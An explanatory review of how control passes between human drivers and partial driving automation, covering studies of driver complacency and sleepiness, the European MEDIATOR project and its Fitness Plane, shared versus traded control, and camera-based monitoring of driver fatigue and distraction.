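# Switching control between a human driver and driving automation according to who is fitter to drive

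## Why control changes hands in partly automated cars

A partly automated car can steer, brake and accelerate by itself on some roads and in some weather, and a person drives it the rest of the time. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) put the share of newly registered vehicles with automation of both steering and speed at around 28% worldwide in 2024. Neither the person nor the automation drives well in every situation, so control passes back and forth between them. One way to decide when it should is the mediating approach, in which a system estimates how fit the driver and the automation each are to drive, now and in the near future, and uses the estimates to decide who has control. Neither has priority by default.

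On a two-hour motorway trip in a car that can hold its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, who is fitter to drive can change several times. For the first half hour the driver is alert, the road is dry and the lane markings are fresh, so it makes little difference to safety who drives. Then the driver tires, and the automation becomes the better driver. Twenty kilometres further on, the lane markings have worn away. The automation can still keep its distance but can't follow the lane, so the tired driver has to steer. When the car reaches new asphalt with clear markings, the automation is the better driver again. After a coffee stop, heavy rain degrades the sensors, and the driver, now fresher, should take over. If a phone message then distracts the driver, neither is fit to drive and the car should come to a safe stop.

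In *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025) use the examples of fading road markings, rain, fatigue and phone messages to show how fitness shifts within a single trip. They plot the shifts on a diagram called the Fitness Plane, with driver fitness on one axis and automation fitness on the other.

### Who does what at levels 2, 3 and 4

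SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021), *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines the usual scale of driving automation, from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full automation everywhere). Van Nes and her co-authors call levels 2, 3 and 4 intermediate because the person and the automation both have a part in the driving at those levels.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
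|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and controls speed | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| Watches the road and responds to events | Driver | Automation | Automation |
| Is the fallback | Driver | Person in the driver's seat, on request | Automation |

The fallback is the person or system that must respond when something fails or when the car is about to leave the conditions the automation can handle. At level 2, the driver watches the road constantly and corrects the automation without waiting for a warning. At level 3, the person may look away but must stay able and ready to resume driving after an alert, called a "request to intervene" in the standard. At level 4, the automation can bring the car to a safe state alone, and the person in the driver's seat counts as a passenger. Control still changes hands at level 4, because a person who uses a level 4 motorway function drives before the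 motorway and again on leaving it.

The scale's levels apply to functions, not to cars. One car may offer plain cruise control on a country road and a level 3 function in a motorway traffic jam, and the driver's duties change with the function. The levels also describe the role the design expects of the driver, even if the driver does something else. SAE International points out that a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

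Every function at these three levels has an operational design domain, the set of conditions (type of road, weather, speed, time of day, area) in which its makers designed it to work. Worn lane markings or heavy rain can put a car outside that domain within seconds. The domain differs between cars, and a software update can widen it, so a driver cannot learn it once and for all. When the car leaves the domain of a level 2 or level 3 function, the driver has to take control from the automation, which is called a takeover. A transfer of control from the driver to the automation is called a handover.

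### What goes wrong between driver and automation

Van Nes and colleagues name several ways this arrangement fails. One is mode confusion, when the driver does not know which functions are on and therefore which parts of the driving are theirs. On the motorway trip, lane-keeping might switch off at the worn markings while the cruise control stays on. The car would hold its speed and feel no different, so nobody would steer for a few seconds.

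A driver who over-relies on the automation knows that it is on but trusts it to do more than it can. Van Nes and her co-authors regard this as almost a logical consequence of giving people systems that work well in many circumstances but not all. Each uneventful hour gives the driver more reason to believe that watching is unnecessary, even though the automation may still meet a situation it cannot handle.

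People perform best under a moderate task load. With too little to do (underload), they get bored and sleepy, and with too much (overload), they get stressed. Monitoring a car that drives itself causes underload even when the driver makes no mistake, and a sudden takeover can cause overload. Partial automation tends to produce the two in sequence, so drivers face the most demand right after a long period with little to do.

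### Does automation dull drivers?

Much of the case for monitoring drivers rests on the claim that automation makes them less alert and attentive. The evidence supports a narrower version of that claim.

In the most direct recent test of the effects of practice, Nkusi and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich had 45 people drive the same simulated 25-minute city commute five times, with one or two days between drives. A level 2 system steered, braked and accelerated, and the drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Cameras tracked their gaze and triggered a warning after they looked away from the road for five seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. The drivers had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach. The experimenters asked them to imagine going home after a busy day and to make themselves comfortable, but reminded them before every drive that monitoring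 was their job.

Twenty-two of the drivers had automation that handled every situation. The other 23 took part in a second study some months later. In that study, the automation reached an announced limit five times in every drive, for example at certain left turns, at a postal van in the lane or in heavy rain. Each time, it gave four seconds' warning and then switched off.

Near the end of the fifth drive, the automation failed without warning for both groups. A construction barrier blocked the lane, with a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before it. The automation neither braked nor changed lane, and the display still showed it as active. A car travelling at 30 km/h took 5.8 seconds to get from the sign to the barrier, which the researchers consider enough time for an attentive driver.

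| | No announced limits earlier | Announced limits in every drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Three collisions among 45 drivers, all of them under a gaze-monitoring system modelled on current European requirements, is a worrying result, but it is less clear that repeated use caused it. The failure came only in the fifth drive, so drivers' responses to it cannot be compared with a first-drive response, and no one encountered the barrier while driving manually. The measures taken in all five drives changed only a little. Drivers in the group without limits trusted the automation more before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. The share of time they spent looking away from the road stayed at about 20%, possibly because the warnings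 kept it there. Single glances away from the road seemed to lengthen over the first four drives, but the researchers did not test that trend statistically, and it partly reversed in the fifth.

The comparison between the two groups is more informative. Drivers who had met announced limits looked at the instrument display more and reacted faster to the silent failure (p = 0.039). Nkusi and her co-authors conclude that the events a driver has experienced shape behaviour more than hours of exposure do. That is plausible, but the two groups were recruited separately, and the group with limits trusted the automation less even before its first drive, so some of the difference was already present. The sample was also young, and 38 of the 45 drivers were men.

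An earlier study on real roads suggests otherwise. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) had 71 people who had never used partial automation drive four cars, a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo, on two interstate highways in Utah. Each person drove the same stretches manually and with the level 2 system on, for about 20 minutes at a time. The researchers measured arousal by heart rate. They measured mental demand by the variation in the time between heartbeats, which shrinks as demand rises, and by how long drivers took to press a switch when a small motor on the arm vibrated, every three to five seconds. None of the three measures differed significantly between manual and automated driving, in either younger or late-middle-aged drivers.

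Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so Lohani and her co-authors also computed Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the data. These favoured the model without any effect of automation by between 2,500 and 5,000 to one, which the researchers call extreme evidence for no difference. That is probably too strong. The other model allowed automation's effect to differ in every combination of age group and car, and Bayes factors penalise such flexibility, so they could favour the no-effect model even if automation had a small uniform effect. Average reaction times were slower with the automation on in seven of the eight combinations, by about 14 milliseconds overall, which is a small effect if it is real.

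The conditions of the Utah study matter more than its statistics. The drivers had slept at least six hours, had passed a breathalyser test and had a researcher in the next seat. They were new to the cars, and they had to press a switch every few seconds, which itself relieves boredom. Lohani and her co-authors warn that experienced users may respond differently.

Sleep seems to explain much of the remaining disagreement. In *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021) compared manual and level 2 driving among 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway, by day after a full night's sleep and by night without one. Automation made drivers somewhat sleepier, mainly at night. By day it had little or no effect, which agrees with the result from Utah. The Swedish team left open whether the car's help with steering and speed makes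 up for the extra sleepiness.

Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) found in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving* that people were sleepier when supervising a simulated self-driving car than when driving it themselves. The 59 participants kept to their usual schedules, sleeping about six hours a night, and spent about 48 minutes on each task. The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, a sign that someone is falling asleep. These averaged 14.5 per session under automation and 5.0 in manual driving in the first experiment, and 6.9 and 0.8 in the second. In both experiments, participants had more than twice as many lapses of attention in a reaction test taken right after supervising as in one taken right after driving. In a third experiment, participants listened to music of their choice. The difference in lapses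 disappeared, but the eye movements still showed more drowsiness under automation (5.8 against 0.8).

These results suggest that automation removes the activity that keeps a tired driver awake, but does not make a rested driver who is new to it drowsy within 20 minutes. This is a problem for any scheme that passes control to the automation when the driver tires, because the drivers who most need to hand over control are also the most likely to become unfit to take it back while the automation is driving.

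Drivers' attention can also wander when they are wide awake, and long trials in ordinary traffic are better evidence of this than heart rates. In *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers and recorded how often they let go of the wheel, used a phone or handled the car's electronics. The volunteers did these things more often the longer they used partial automation. Drivers seem to stay more engaged when they still have to steer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that drivers of a Volvo disengaged more as the weeks passed when they used lane centring and adaptive cruise control together, but disengaged less than in manual driving when they used adaptive cruise control alone.

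Not all drivers became more distracted over time. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) ran another four-week trial, reported in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, one of the three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time with the automation on, and about as much in the first two weeks as in the last two.

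### The MEDIATOR project

The fullest attempt to build a system around these problems is MEDIATOR, a European research project that ran from May 2019 to April 2023. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme funded it, and SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, coordinated it under Nicole van Nes, who later restated its main ideas in the 2025 paper on the intermediate levels. TU Delft's *Mediator* page lists twelve partners. The research partners were SWOV, TU Delft, Ben-Gurion University in Israel, Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany, Sweden's road and transport research institute and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The companies were Fiat Chrysler, Autoliv, Altran, Cygnify, Zenuity and Kongsberg Maritime.

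In *Mediating between human driver and automation*, the project's opening review, Christoph, Cleij and colleagues (2019) found that systems that mediate between an operator and automation go back several decades in aviation and the military. This makes it less surprising that the project's partners include an aerospace centre and a maritime firm. The idea was fairly new for cars, and the partners set out to build a prototype, the Mediator system, for automation levels 2 to 4.

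CORDIS's *MEdiating between Driver and Intelligent Automated Transport systems on Our Roads*, the project's final summary in the EU's research database, describes four modules:

- Driver monitoring estimates the driver's fatigue, distraction and discomfort.
- Automation monitoring estimates whether the automation can drive at a given level now and in the near future, which also yields a time budget, the time left before the available level changes.
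- Decision logic turns the two estimates into an action, such as recommending a switch of control, alerting a distracted driver or, in an emergency, enforcing a response.
- The interface between driver and car shows who is in control and for how long, and carries the messages by which control changes hands.

The partners built the system into six prototypes: two driving simulators, a virtual-reality set-up, two vehicles and a computer simulation. Each covered different aspects of the system, and more than 200 people took part in the trials.

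## How the mediating approach differs from driver priority and automation priority

MEDIATOR's partners presented their system as a break with designs that put either the driver or the automation first. Christoph and colleagues made the point in one sentence of the project's opening review, and van Nes and colleagues repeated it in 2025. They do not define the two views they reject, so any definition of driver priority or automation priority is a reconstruction, based on how cars work and on older research into dividing work between people and machines. On that basis, the three rules are:

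- Under driver priority, the driver's choice settles who drives, whatever state the driver is in.
- Under automation priority, the automation drives whenever it can, and the person is its fallback.
- Under mediation, whichever of the two is fitter for the road ahead should drive, and neither has standing priority.

Adaptive cruise control comes close to driver priority. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) uses it as an example of a driver delegating part of the driving: the driver switches it on for the motorway and keeps steering while it controls the speed. Touching the brake switches it off. Basic versions work the same way whether the driver is sleepy or alert.

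Under the aviation principle of human-centred automation, which supports this rule, the human operator must keep final authority, and only the operator may decide when tasks pass between human and machine. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, doubts that this is always best, because the person who most needs help may be the least able to ask for it. The experiments he reviews had mixed results. In one, people doing several tasks at once managed their resources more efficiently when they could decide whether to switch the automation on. In another, tired people were less likely to switch it on even when they were supposed to. Leaving the choice to the driver therefore seems to work until the driver is tired or overloaded, which is when the choice matters most.

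Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system, as the company described it in 2021, is close to automation priority, although the driver still chooses whether to switch it on. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reports that the system worked on specific motorway sections at up to 60 km/h, let the driver work or read the news, and could give ten seconds' notice of a takeover. Once switched on, it drives for as long as conditions allow, and the driver is there to take over when they no longer do.

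This way of dividing work has an older name, leftover allocation, because designers automate every function they can and leave the rest to people. Merat and Louw (2020) argue in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* that the rapid introduction of automation has put drivers in this position. The remaining tasks tend to be difficult, and they fall to a person who may not have been driving for some time.

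Few cars follow either rule strictly. A car with adaptive cruise control may also have automatic emergency braking, which acts without waiting for the driver, but only in the last second or so before a collision.

### The Fitness Plane

Mediation uses the Fitness Plane to tell which situation the car is in. Driver fitness declines from left to right, and automation fitness from bottom to top. Each axis has two markers, a minus sign where performance is partly degraded and an exclamation mark where the driver or the automation is unfit to drive. A trip traces a path across the plane, and van Nes and colleagues describe what should happen in each corner.

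| | Driver fit (left) | Driver unfit (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation unfit (top) | Driver drives | Car comes to a safe stop |
| Automation fit (bottom) | Driver chooses who drives | Automation drives |

When the driver and the automation are both fit to drive, which van Nes and colleagues call the green zone, the driver may drive or hand over control. If the driver keeps control, the automation can stand by as a backup or offer to take over for the driver's comfort. Mediation amounts to driver priority in this zone, since the system does not take control from a competent driver just because the automation would do slightly better.

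When only the driver is fit, as in heavy rain, the driver should drive. Once the rain eases and the automation recovers, the car is back in the green zone and the driver can hand over control again. Automation can also be fit for only part of the task. Where the lane markings have worn away, van Nes and her co-authors would count the steering function as unfit and the speed function as fit. A single point on the plane cannot show that, so a working system would need a separate point for each function.

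When only the automation is fit to drive, it should take control or offer to. A driver who is steering by hand and starts reading a message on a phone becomes unfit within a second or two, but can recover just as quickly by looking up. A tired driver becomes unfit gradually and tends to stay that way. Switching control therefore makes more sense for the tired driver, while an alert may be enough for the distracted one.

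When neither the driver nor the automation is fit, the car should stop safely as a last resort. Van Nes and her co-authors do not consider this a satisfactory solution, and a car standing on a motorway is also a hazard. They want the system to keep the car out of this red zone by ensuring that at least one of the two stays fit. For the automation, this means backup systems and forecasts of conditions known to impair the sensors, so that the driver gets early warning of a coming change. For the driver, it means corrective actions, such as a firm suggestion to stop for coffee, and preventive actions, such as giving a bored driver something to do.

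The diagram's four corner rules do not settle who should drive in the states between the corners, where the driver, the automation or both are degraded but not unfit. Christoph and colleagues partly answer this by allowing a driver who is not completely fit to keep control if that is still the safer option, as long as the system also acts to improve the driver's fitness or stop it from getting worse. For example, a slightly tired driver in heavy rain would keep driving, with some prompting. In such cases, the system has to judge whether the driver and the automation are each fit enough and also which is fitter. The second judgement is harder because it requires comparing a person and a machine on the same scale. Van Nes and colleagues acknowledge that the markers on the diagram's axes still need precise definitions.

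### Driving context as a third dimension

How fit a driver needs to be depends on the road. A level of attention that is enough for an empty motorway may not be enough for roadworks or a street full of cyclists. Van Nes and colleagues therefore add a third axis, driving context, which covers the weather, the condition of the road and the traffic. When the context becomes more demanding, the car can move out of the green zone even if the driver's own state has not changed.

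The idea comes from Ray Fuller's 2005 task-capability model, in which drivers make errors when the demands of the task exceed their capability. Christoph and colleagues divide capability into stable competence, which depends on factors such as age and experience, and temporary state, which depends on factors such as fatigue and distraction. A tired but experienced driver and an alert novice may therefore be equally capable at a given moment. MEDIATOR extended the comparison to the automation, which also has general capabilities and a current state.

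Fuller's model only partly fits the mediating approach. It gives a threshold for a single driver, so it can help judge whether the driver or the automation is fit enough, but not which is fitter when both are fit enough or neither is.

Rain lowers automation fitness by degrading the sensors, and it also makes driving harder, which raises the fitness that either the driver or the automation needs. A system that accounted only for the degraded sensors would hand control to the driver in every downpour without checking whether the driver could cope with the conditions.

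### Three events under the three rules

The differences are easiest to see in particular events. The table's entries for mediation follow van Nes and her co-authors, and the others are inferred from the reconstructed definitions.

| | Driver priority | Automation priority | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver steering by hand starts texting on a clear motorway | The driver keeps control unless they choose to hand over | The automation would already be driving, so the texting matters only if a takeover is near | The system alerts the driver, and the automation takes control or offers to |
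| Heavy rain sets in while the automation drives and the driver is alert | The driver takes over whenever they see fit | The automation drives up to its limit, then the driver must take over | The driver takes over, if possible before the sensors degrade |
| The automation is driving a drowsy driver towards the end of its operational design domain | The driver takes over on choosing to, drowsy or not | The automation drives to the boundary, then the drowsy driver must take over | The system tries to restore the driver's fitness before the boundary, and stops the car safely if that fails |

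When rain threatens to make the sensors fail, all three rules put an alert driver in control, differing only in when they do so. The timing matters because a driver who takes over before the sensors fail has time to look around first. Much everyday driving is probably like this, with a competent driver and an obvious reason to switch, and mediation can add little there beyond an earlier warning.

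Unlike the other two approaches, driver priority can leave a texting driver in control, because only the driver can correct the situation and they are looking at a phone. Automation priority avoids this problem by having the automation do all the driving on a clear motorway, even when the person wants to drive and is fit to do so. Mediation lets that person drive until they reach for the phone.

Both priority rules can leave the drowsy driver in control of the car. Under driver priority, this can happen because nobody checks the driver's state. Under automation priority, it can happen because the person is the fallback by definition, and the automation keeps driving for as long as it can while the person gets sleepier. Designers of level 3 and 4 systems can reduce the risk with a safe stop, but the person's fitness still plays no part in deciding when control should change hands. Only mediation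 treats the driver's drowsiness and the automation's approaching limit as a single problem that needs attention several minutes before that limit is reached.

Mediation may not solve that problem. A drowsy driver may not become fit in the time left, and the system can act early only if it knows where the boundary is. How fit the driver must be also depends on what lies beyond the boundary. Merat and Louw point out that a driver moving from an area of level 4 driving to one where only level 2 works has to start monitoring the road, while a driver entering an area without automation must also resume steering and speed control.

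### Earlier work on moving tasks between people and machines

The idea of giving control to whoever is better able to exercise it is much older than MEDIATOR. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. People were better at improvising and exercising judgement, for example, and machines at responding quickly and repeating a routine. Designers could give each function to whichever was better at it, a method called comparison allocation. Mediation uses the same comparison but repeats it throughout the trip.

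Inagaki explains that comparing people with machines once is not enough, because people may be better at a task in general and still do it badly after long hours or under time pressure. Designers therefore have to decide who does what and when. In his example, airline pilots usually steer and control the climb themselves during takeoff, often leave both to the automation during the cruise, and may take back one of them for the landing. If each of these two functions had to belong permanently to either the pilots or the automation, there would be only four possible designs, and none would be practical.

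Research on changing the allocation of tasks during operation began in 1974, in a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence for cockpits. The researchers found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. They also noticed that either could do many of the tasks acceptably, so neither needed to be assigned those tasks permanently.

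Inagaki reserves the word "adaptive" for schemes that move tasks according to a criterion, such as workload or performance. If a change of wind forces a crew to use a runway that has no equipment for automatic landing, the pilots have to fly the approach by hand. Control passes to them without any assessment of whether they are fit to fly it, so the allocation is dynamic but not adaptive. The same is true of an ordinary takeover request at the edge of the operational design domain. Mediation is adaptive in Inagaki's sense because an estimate of fitness triggers the change of control.

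He also sets out three kinds of trigger. A critical event, such as an engine failure, is the simplest to build in but doesn't show how a particular operator is coping. Measurements of the operator do, but they tend to detect a decline only after it has begun. A good model of the operator can give earlier warning but is hard to build. The Mediator system uses all three, since it has to detect the end of the operational design domain, monitor the driver and predict the driver's state.

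Adaptive systems can impair performance when they switch too often. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted people's performance. On a road with patchy lane markings, a system that always gave control to the fitter of the two could switch that frequently. A mediating system therefore needs to switch less readily, even if this sometimes leaves the slightly less fit of the two in control.

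Inagaki's best-known argument is about who should decide when to switch control. He modelled an engine failure during takeoff, when the crew has a second or two to choose between stopping and flying on. They should stop below a critical speed and continue above it. His model allowed for false alarms and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. He found that the pilot should decide well below the critical speed, and that the computer should decide close to that speed if the pilot might hesitate. As in the mediating approach, neither has fixed priority, and who decides depends on the situation. However, the model covers a well-defined choice between two options, which drivers seldom face. In *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005) applied the question of trading control to cars with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, whose drivers may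 trust the systems too much.

A second line of work came from Frank Flemisch and others in Germany, and Christoph and colleagues use it as a basis for designing cooperation between driver and car. It separates four things that people tend to lump together as "control". Ability is having the means to carry out a task, authority is being allowed to, control is actually influencing what happens, and responsibility is being accountable for it. Authority includes both the authority to control the car and the authority to change who controls it. The four should match, so that nobody has authority beyond their ability or responsibility beyond their authority. A drowsy driver who serves as the automation's fallback does not meet this standard, because they are still responsible for driving but no longer able to do it. Mediation can be seen as an attempt to keep authority matched to ability from minute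 to minute.

Responsibility can also be a reason to return control to the driver. In HAVEit, an earlier European project on highly automated cars and trucks that applied Flemisch's concepts, the automation could start a transfer of control back to a driver who seemed drowsy or distracted, because the driver remained responsible. If the driver did not respond, the vehicle came to a safe stop. A mediating system would monitor the driver in much the same way, but would tend to keep control away from a driver in that state.

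Christoph and colleagues list other forerunners. Pilot's Associate, a US military programme, assessed the situation around a fighter aircraft, planned tactics and estimated what the pilot intended to do. GIDS and DAISY, driver-assistance systems of the 1990s, adapted their warnings to the driver but did not transfer control between driver and car. AdaptIVe, a later project, came closer to the mediating approach by adjusting the level of automation to the situation and the driver's state. In 2019, Christoph and colleagues found no system equivalent to the one they planned. Most of its components already existed, and they mainly added the plan to combine them in one system for ordinary drivers, who lack a pilot's training.

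### Trading control or sharing it

So far, control has meant something that either the driver or the automation has. That is traded control, in which they perform a task at different times. In shared control, they work on the same task at the same time. Wang and colleagues describe a common way to combine their inputs:

*u*ₛ = *λu*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*u*꜀

Here *u*ₕ is the driver's input, *u*꜀ is the automation's, and *u*ₛ is what the vehicle receives. The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1. The driver has full control at 1, the automation has full control at 0, and each contributes half at 0.5. Traded control switches *λ* between 0 and 1, while shared control uses the values in between. Designers can fix *λ* or let it vary with the driver's state, so a shared system could use a fitness estimate to adjust *λ* gradually where a traded system would switch.

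De Winter and colleagues set out the case for each in a paper that grew out of ten years of classroom debates. They start from six pitfalls of automation:

1. People lose awareness of the situation around them or of which functions are on.
2. They lose skill through lack of practice.
3. Their workload swings between too little and too much.
4. They change their behaviour in ways that use up the safety gain, for example by driving faster.
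5. They misuse automation by relying on it more than it deserves.
6. They disuse it, leaving it off when it would help.

David Abbink argues that trading control causes these pitfalls and that sharing it is the remedy. He favours haptic shared control, in which the driver keeps hold of the steering wheel and feels the automation's intended steering as gentle forces that can be followed or resisted. In one simulator experiment, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had been supervising the automation ran off it. Abbink would accept traded control only once manufacturers take responsibility for what happens while the automation is on.

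Joost de Winter answers that sharing control still lets human error affect the driving, for very little gain. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 cm from the lane centre with haptic guidance and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 km/h rather than 106 km/h. The forces on the wheel become a nuisance when the driver wants to change lane while the automation is steering to stay in it.

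His most striking figures come from a simulator experiment on emergency steering. He calculates that if the automation steered correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions with the automation in sole control. Strong haptic guidance would lead to 55 and weak guidance to 228, because drivers often fail to steer correctly even with help. The calculation is fair for emergencies, where human reactions are too slow, but it is of little use for judging ordinary driving. Abbink's curve experiment is just as selective, because it tests a total failure in the worst place for one to happen.

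Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, thinks the two assume different driving environments. In simple environments, the automation can announce a takeover well in advance and drivers make few mistakes, so trading control works well, provided that the car can also bring itself to safety. In complex environments, the automation may reach its limits without warning, and a driver who is already steering can correct it at once. In the most complex settings, such as city centres with mixed traffic, even shared control must be replaced by manual driving. He presents this as a hypothesis, and few experiments have compared trading and sharing directly. In his test-track study, the same automation steered too close to a parked car under both arrangements. Drivers preferred sharing control, although they had to push against the wheel to correct the steering.

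Mediation depends heavily on the time budget because it mostly trades control between driver and automation, which works only if the system can predict a change far enough ahead. The system can often do this on a mapped motorway, but often not in a city. Van Nes and colleagues see promise in shared control, but they propose it for the green zone, where both driver and automation are fit. By Petermeijer's argument, shared control would be more useful near the edge of that zone, where the automation still works but might fail without warning.

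### Which pitfalls mediation avoids

Mediation mostly trades control, so it would be expected to have the same six pitfalls unless its design counters them. It counters uneven workload best. Preventive actions are meant to keep the driver from getting too bored, and early notice of a takeover spreads the demand over a longer time. It can also counter misuse directly by alerting a driver who has stopped watching while the automation still needs supervision, but this depends on how well it monitors the driver. Gaze monitoring did not prevent every collision in the Munich experiment, and drivers may come to over-rely on the mediating system as they do on the automation.

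The effect on awareness is harder to predict. The system checks whether the driver is paying attention and shows who is in control, which should help. But it also changes control more often, which creates more chances to be wrong about who is doing what. In Inagaki's example from adaptive cruise control, another car cuts in and the driver assumes that the automation has detected it and will brake, but the automation is still following the car further ahead. Telling the driver that the automation is in control would not prevent a collision in this case, because the driver needs to know what the automation has detected.

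Mediation does little about the loss of skill. Drivers can choose to practise in the green zone, but those who always hand over will drive mainly when the automation cannot, in bad weather or on poor roads. De Winter and colleagues find the evidence on skill loss through automation thin and largely correlational. They reproduce a laboratory study from 1958 in which people practised keeping a model aeroplane on target and then stopped for a year or two. They performed worse when they resumed but recovered in about 15 minutes. That is reassuring for someone who goes back to driving every day, but a driver taking over from automation may have only seconds.

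The scheme does not account for how it might change drivers' behaviour. People might set out tired on a night drive they would otherwise have put off, because they expect the car to take over. The Fitness Plane tracks fitness during a trip, so it would register the tiredness but not the decision to drive in that state.

A mediating system could reduce or increase disuse of automation. Van Nes and colleagues expect it to introduce drivers to functions they have overlooked. But in any warning system, earlier warnings mean more false alarms and later ones leave less time to react, and in a mediating system this trade-off applies to both the driver and the automation. Van Nes and colleagues suggest making alerts gradually more insistent, so that a phone call does not end abruptly at the first sign of distraction. If the alerts still annoy drivers enough that they switch the system off, the car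 returns to driver priority.

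## Estimating whether the driver is fit to drive

A monitoring system has to infer fitness to drive in two steps, because no sensor measures it. The system first infers fatigue and distraction from signs such as how far the driver's eyelids are open, which a camera can record, and each heartbeat, which an electrode can pick up. It then infers fitness from fatigue and distraction.

*Guidelines for monitoring degraded driver performance* (Ahlström, De Winkel and colleagues, 2023), written at the end of the MEDIATOR project, divides estimating the driver's state into three steps. Sensors collect images and heart signals, software extracts markers such as gaze direction or blink length, and further software estimates the driver's state from those markers. *Driver-state characterization via triad of states, indicators, and sensors* lists five states to estimate: drowsiness, mental workload, distraction,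 emotions and being under the influence. MEDIATOR's partners chose to estimate fatigue, distraction and discomfort.

Automation narrows the choice of sensors. Many drowsiness detectors rely on steering, because alert drivers make frequent small corrections and drowsy ones make rare large ones, but that sign disappears when the automation steers. Recording brain activity has the strongest scientific support, but the driver would have to wear electrodes on the head. That leaves mainly cameras and heart sensors. Infrared cameras work in the dark and through most sunglasses, but a hand, a laptop or the steering wheel can block their view. MEDIATOR tried electrodes in the steering wheel, which gave fair heart readings only while drivers kept both hands on it. Both sensors work worst when the automation is driving, because the driver is then free to let go of the wheel and open a laptop that may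 block the camera.

### Fatigue and the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale

Tired people blink slowly and struggle to keep their eyes open. A common measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of eyelid closure over a period of time. Their heartbeat also slows and becomes less regular as they fall asleep, although the effort to stay awake counteracts this. Software needs between ten seconds and five minutes to recognise fatigue from such signs. That is fast enough for early tiredness but can be too slow for a microsleep, which requires a response within seconds.

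To find out which markers indicate fatigue, developers need a separate measure of how sleepy people are. Most use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means extremely alert, 3 alert, 5 neither alert nor sleepy, and 6 some signs of sleepiness. A rating of 7 means sleepy but able to stay awake without effort, 8 means staying awake takes some effort, and 9 means fighting sleep. Participants in *UL-DD* (2025), a set of recordings for developing drowsiness detectors, rated their sleepiness every four minutes during 40-minute sessions.

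Drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness are useful but rough. *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research*, a 2025 review, cites a test in which 16 women rated themselves eight times a day for three days. Higher ratings were associated with slower reactions, more lapses and changes in brain activity, but the correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.56). In a 2026 simulator study, *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, measured drowsiness was associated with crashes, but the sleepiness drivers reported was not.

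Some researchers ask observers to judge sleepiness instead. For *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* (2025), five people rated the drivers' sleepiness from videos of their faces. Such ratings correlate with the Karolinska scale, but they are a doubtful check on a camera system, because the observers and the system both rely on the face and could make the same mistakes.

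Developers also disagree about where sleepiness begins. MEDIATOR's partners classed ratings of 7 and above as sleepy, while EU rules require a warning only from 8, according to *Early Drowsiness Detection via Second-Order Derivative Analysis of Heart Rate Variability*. The developers Ahlström and colleagues interviewed used various cut-offs. Some left out the intermediate ratings of 6 and 7 when training their systems, and some adjusted or dropped ratings that seemed clearly wrong. If a test also leaves out the borderline cases, the detector will perform better than it would in a car, where drivers pass through intermediate levels of sleepiness.

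Even a correct measurement of tiredness does not show its cause. A driver tired from heavy traffic would benefit from more automation, one tired from boredom needs more to do, and one who has slept too little needs sleep. Sensor readings are much the same in all three cases, and no current method can distinguish them in real time.

### Distraction and discomfort

MEDIATOR's partners treated distraction mainly as looking away from the road for too long or too often. A camera tracked the driver's eyes, and an algorithm called AttenD converted the glances into a score. *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked in one of the test cars.

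The score is a time buffer of two seconds. It drains while the driver looks away and refills while the driver looks at the road. The system classes the driver as distracted when the buffer is empty. One long glance away can empty it, or several short ones with too little time between them. The algorithm allows an extra second for glances at the mirrors or instruments. If the camera can't track the driver's eyes, the algorithm uses head direction instead.

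An empty buffer triggers a first warning. A second follows if the first has lasted more than 15 seconds and the driver has looked away for more than 9 seconds in total. The third and most urgent warning comes after another 15 seconds if the driver's total time looking away has passed 14 seconds. The warnings could arrive several seconds late because the decision logic ran only once a second. Drivers also found it hard to tell what had caused the warnings.

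The two-second limit is loosely based on findings that drivers seldom look away from the road for longer and that longer glances are dangerous. The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP uses a limit of three seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres. Ahlström and colleagues see no theoretical reason for three seconds and would prefer a limit that varies with the complexity of the traffic.

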